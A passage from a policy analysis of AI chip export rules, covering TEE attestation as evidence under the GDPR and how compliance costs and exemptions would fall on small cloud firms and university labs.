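As an easy first step, a regulator could say that, under the GDPR's exemption for unreadable data, an attested TEE counts as evidence that an intruder elsewhere in the provider's system couldn't read the records. An attestation report should not be enough by itself, because NEAR AI's server would have passed a normal attestation check while an attacker was inside. The provider would also have to show that its software was current and that nobody had entered the TEE.

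### Small clouds and universities

Compliance costs per chip depend heavily on how many chips an owner has. If an annual inspection costs $20,000, a cloud company with 10,000 chips pays $2 per chip and a university with 16 chips pays $1,250. Location signals spread the cost more evenly. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that landmarks would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, which comes to $2.50–12.50 per chip if they served a million chips. Location signals, the option that worries the chip industry most, could therefore be the cheapest for a small foreign laboratory if its chips are online and somebody else maintains the software. For clusters with no internet connection, the Center for AI Safety points to the Act's on-site audits, so these owners would have to pay the higher cost.

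The June text has no minimum cluster size. A university in Kuala Lumpur that imports eight accelerators falls under the same section as a company that imports 80,000. The text excludes chips already in the United States, so American universities and domestic clouds are largely outside it. It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, ordinary processors, most network switch chips, and factories that only make chips to others' designs.

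An exemption for small buyers would be easy to abuse. If it covered anyone with fewer than 100 chips, a smuggler could move 10,000 chips through 102 front companies. Varying the check by buyer is safer than exempting small buyers from it. The department could ask a known university in an allied country for an annual inventory with photographs and serial numbers, and send inspectors only if something looked wrong. The text also requires the department to allow reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before anyone has to report it, which matters to a laboratory with one part-time engineer.

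Private rules may reach small companies sooner and with fewer protections. NVIDIA's new condition applies to foreign companies that rent out GPUs, some of them far smaller than the largest American cloud companies. NVIDIA also says it is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. A supplier can impose such terms without public consultation, while the June text requires the department to publish draft rules and invite comments. A small cloud company that dislikes the Act might prefer it to conditions that its only practical supplier can change at will.

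The size problem is worse for laws that limit computing instead of exports. A handful of accelerators can pass the EU's lower threshold within a year, so a duty to account for every chip-hour above that level would apply to many university groups. The EU's AI Act already exempts models built solely for scientific research. A future accounting rule could also exempt facilities with too few chips to reach the limit. An inspector can check a facility's total capacity by counting its chips, and exempt operators would not have to produce a receipt for every job.
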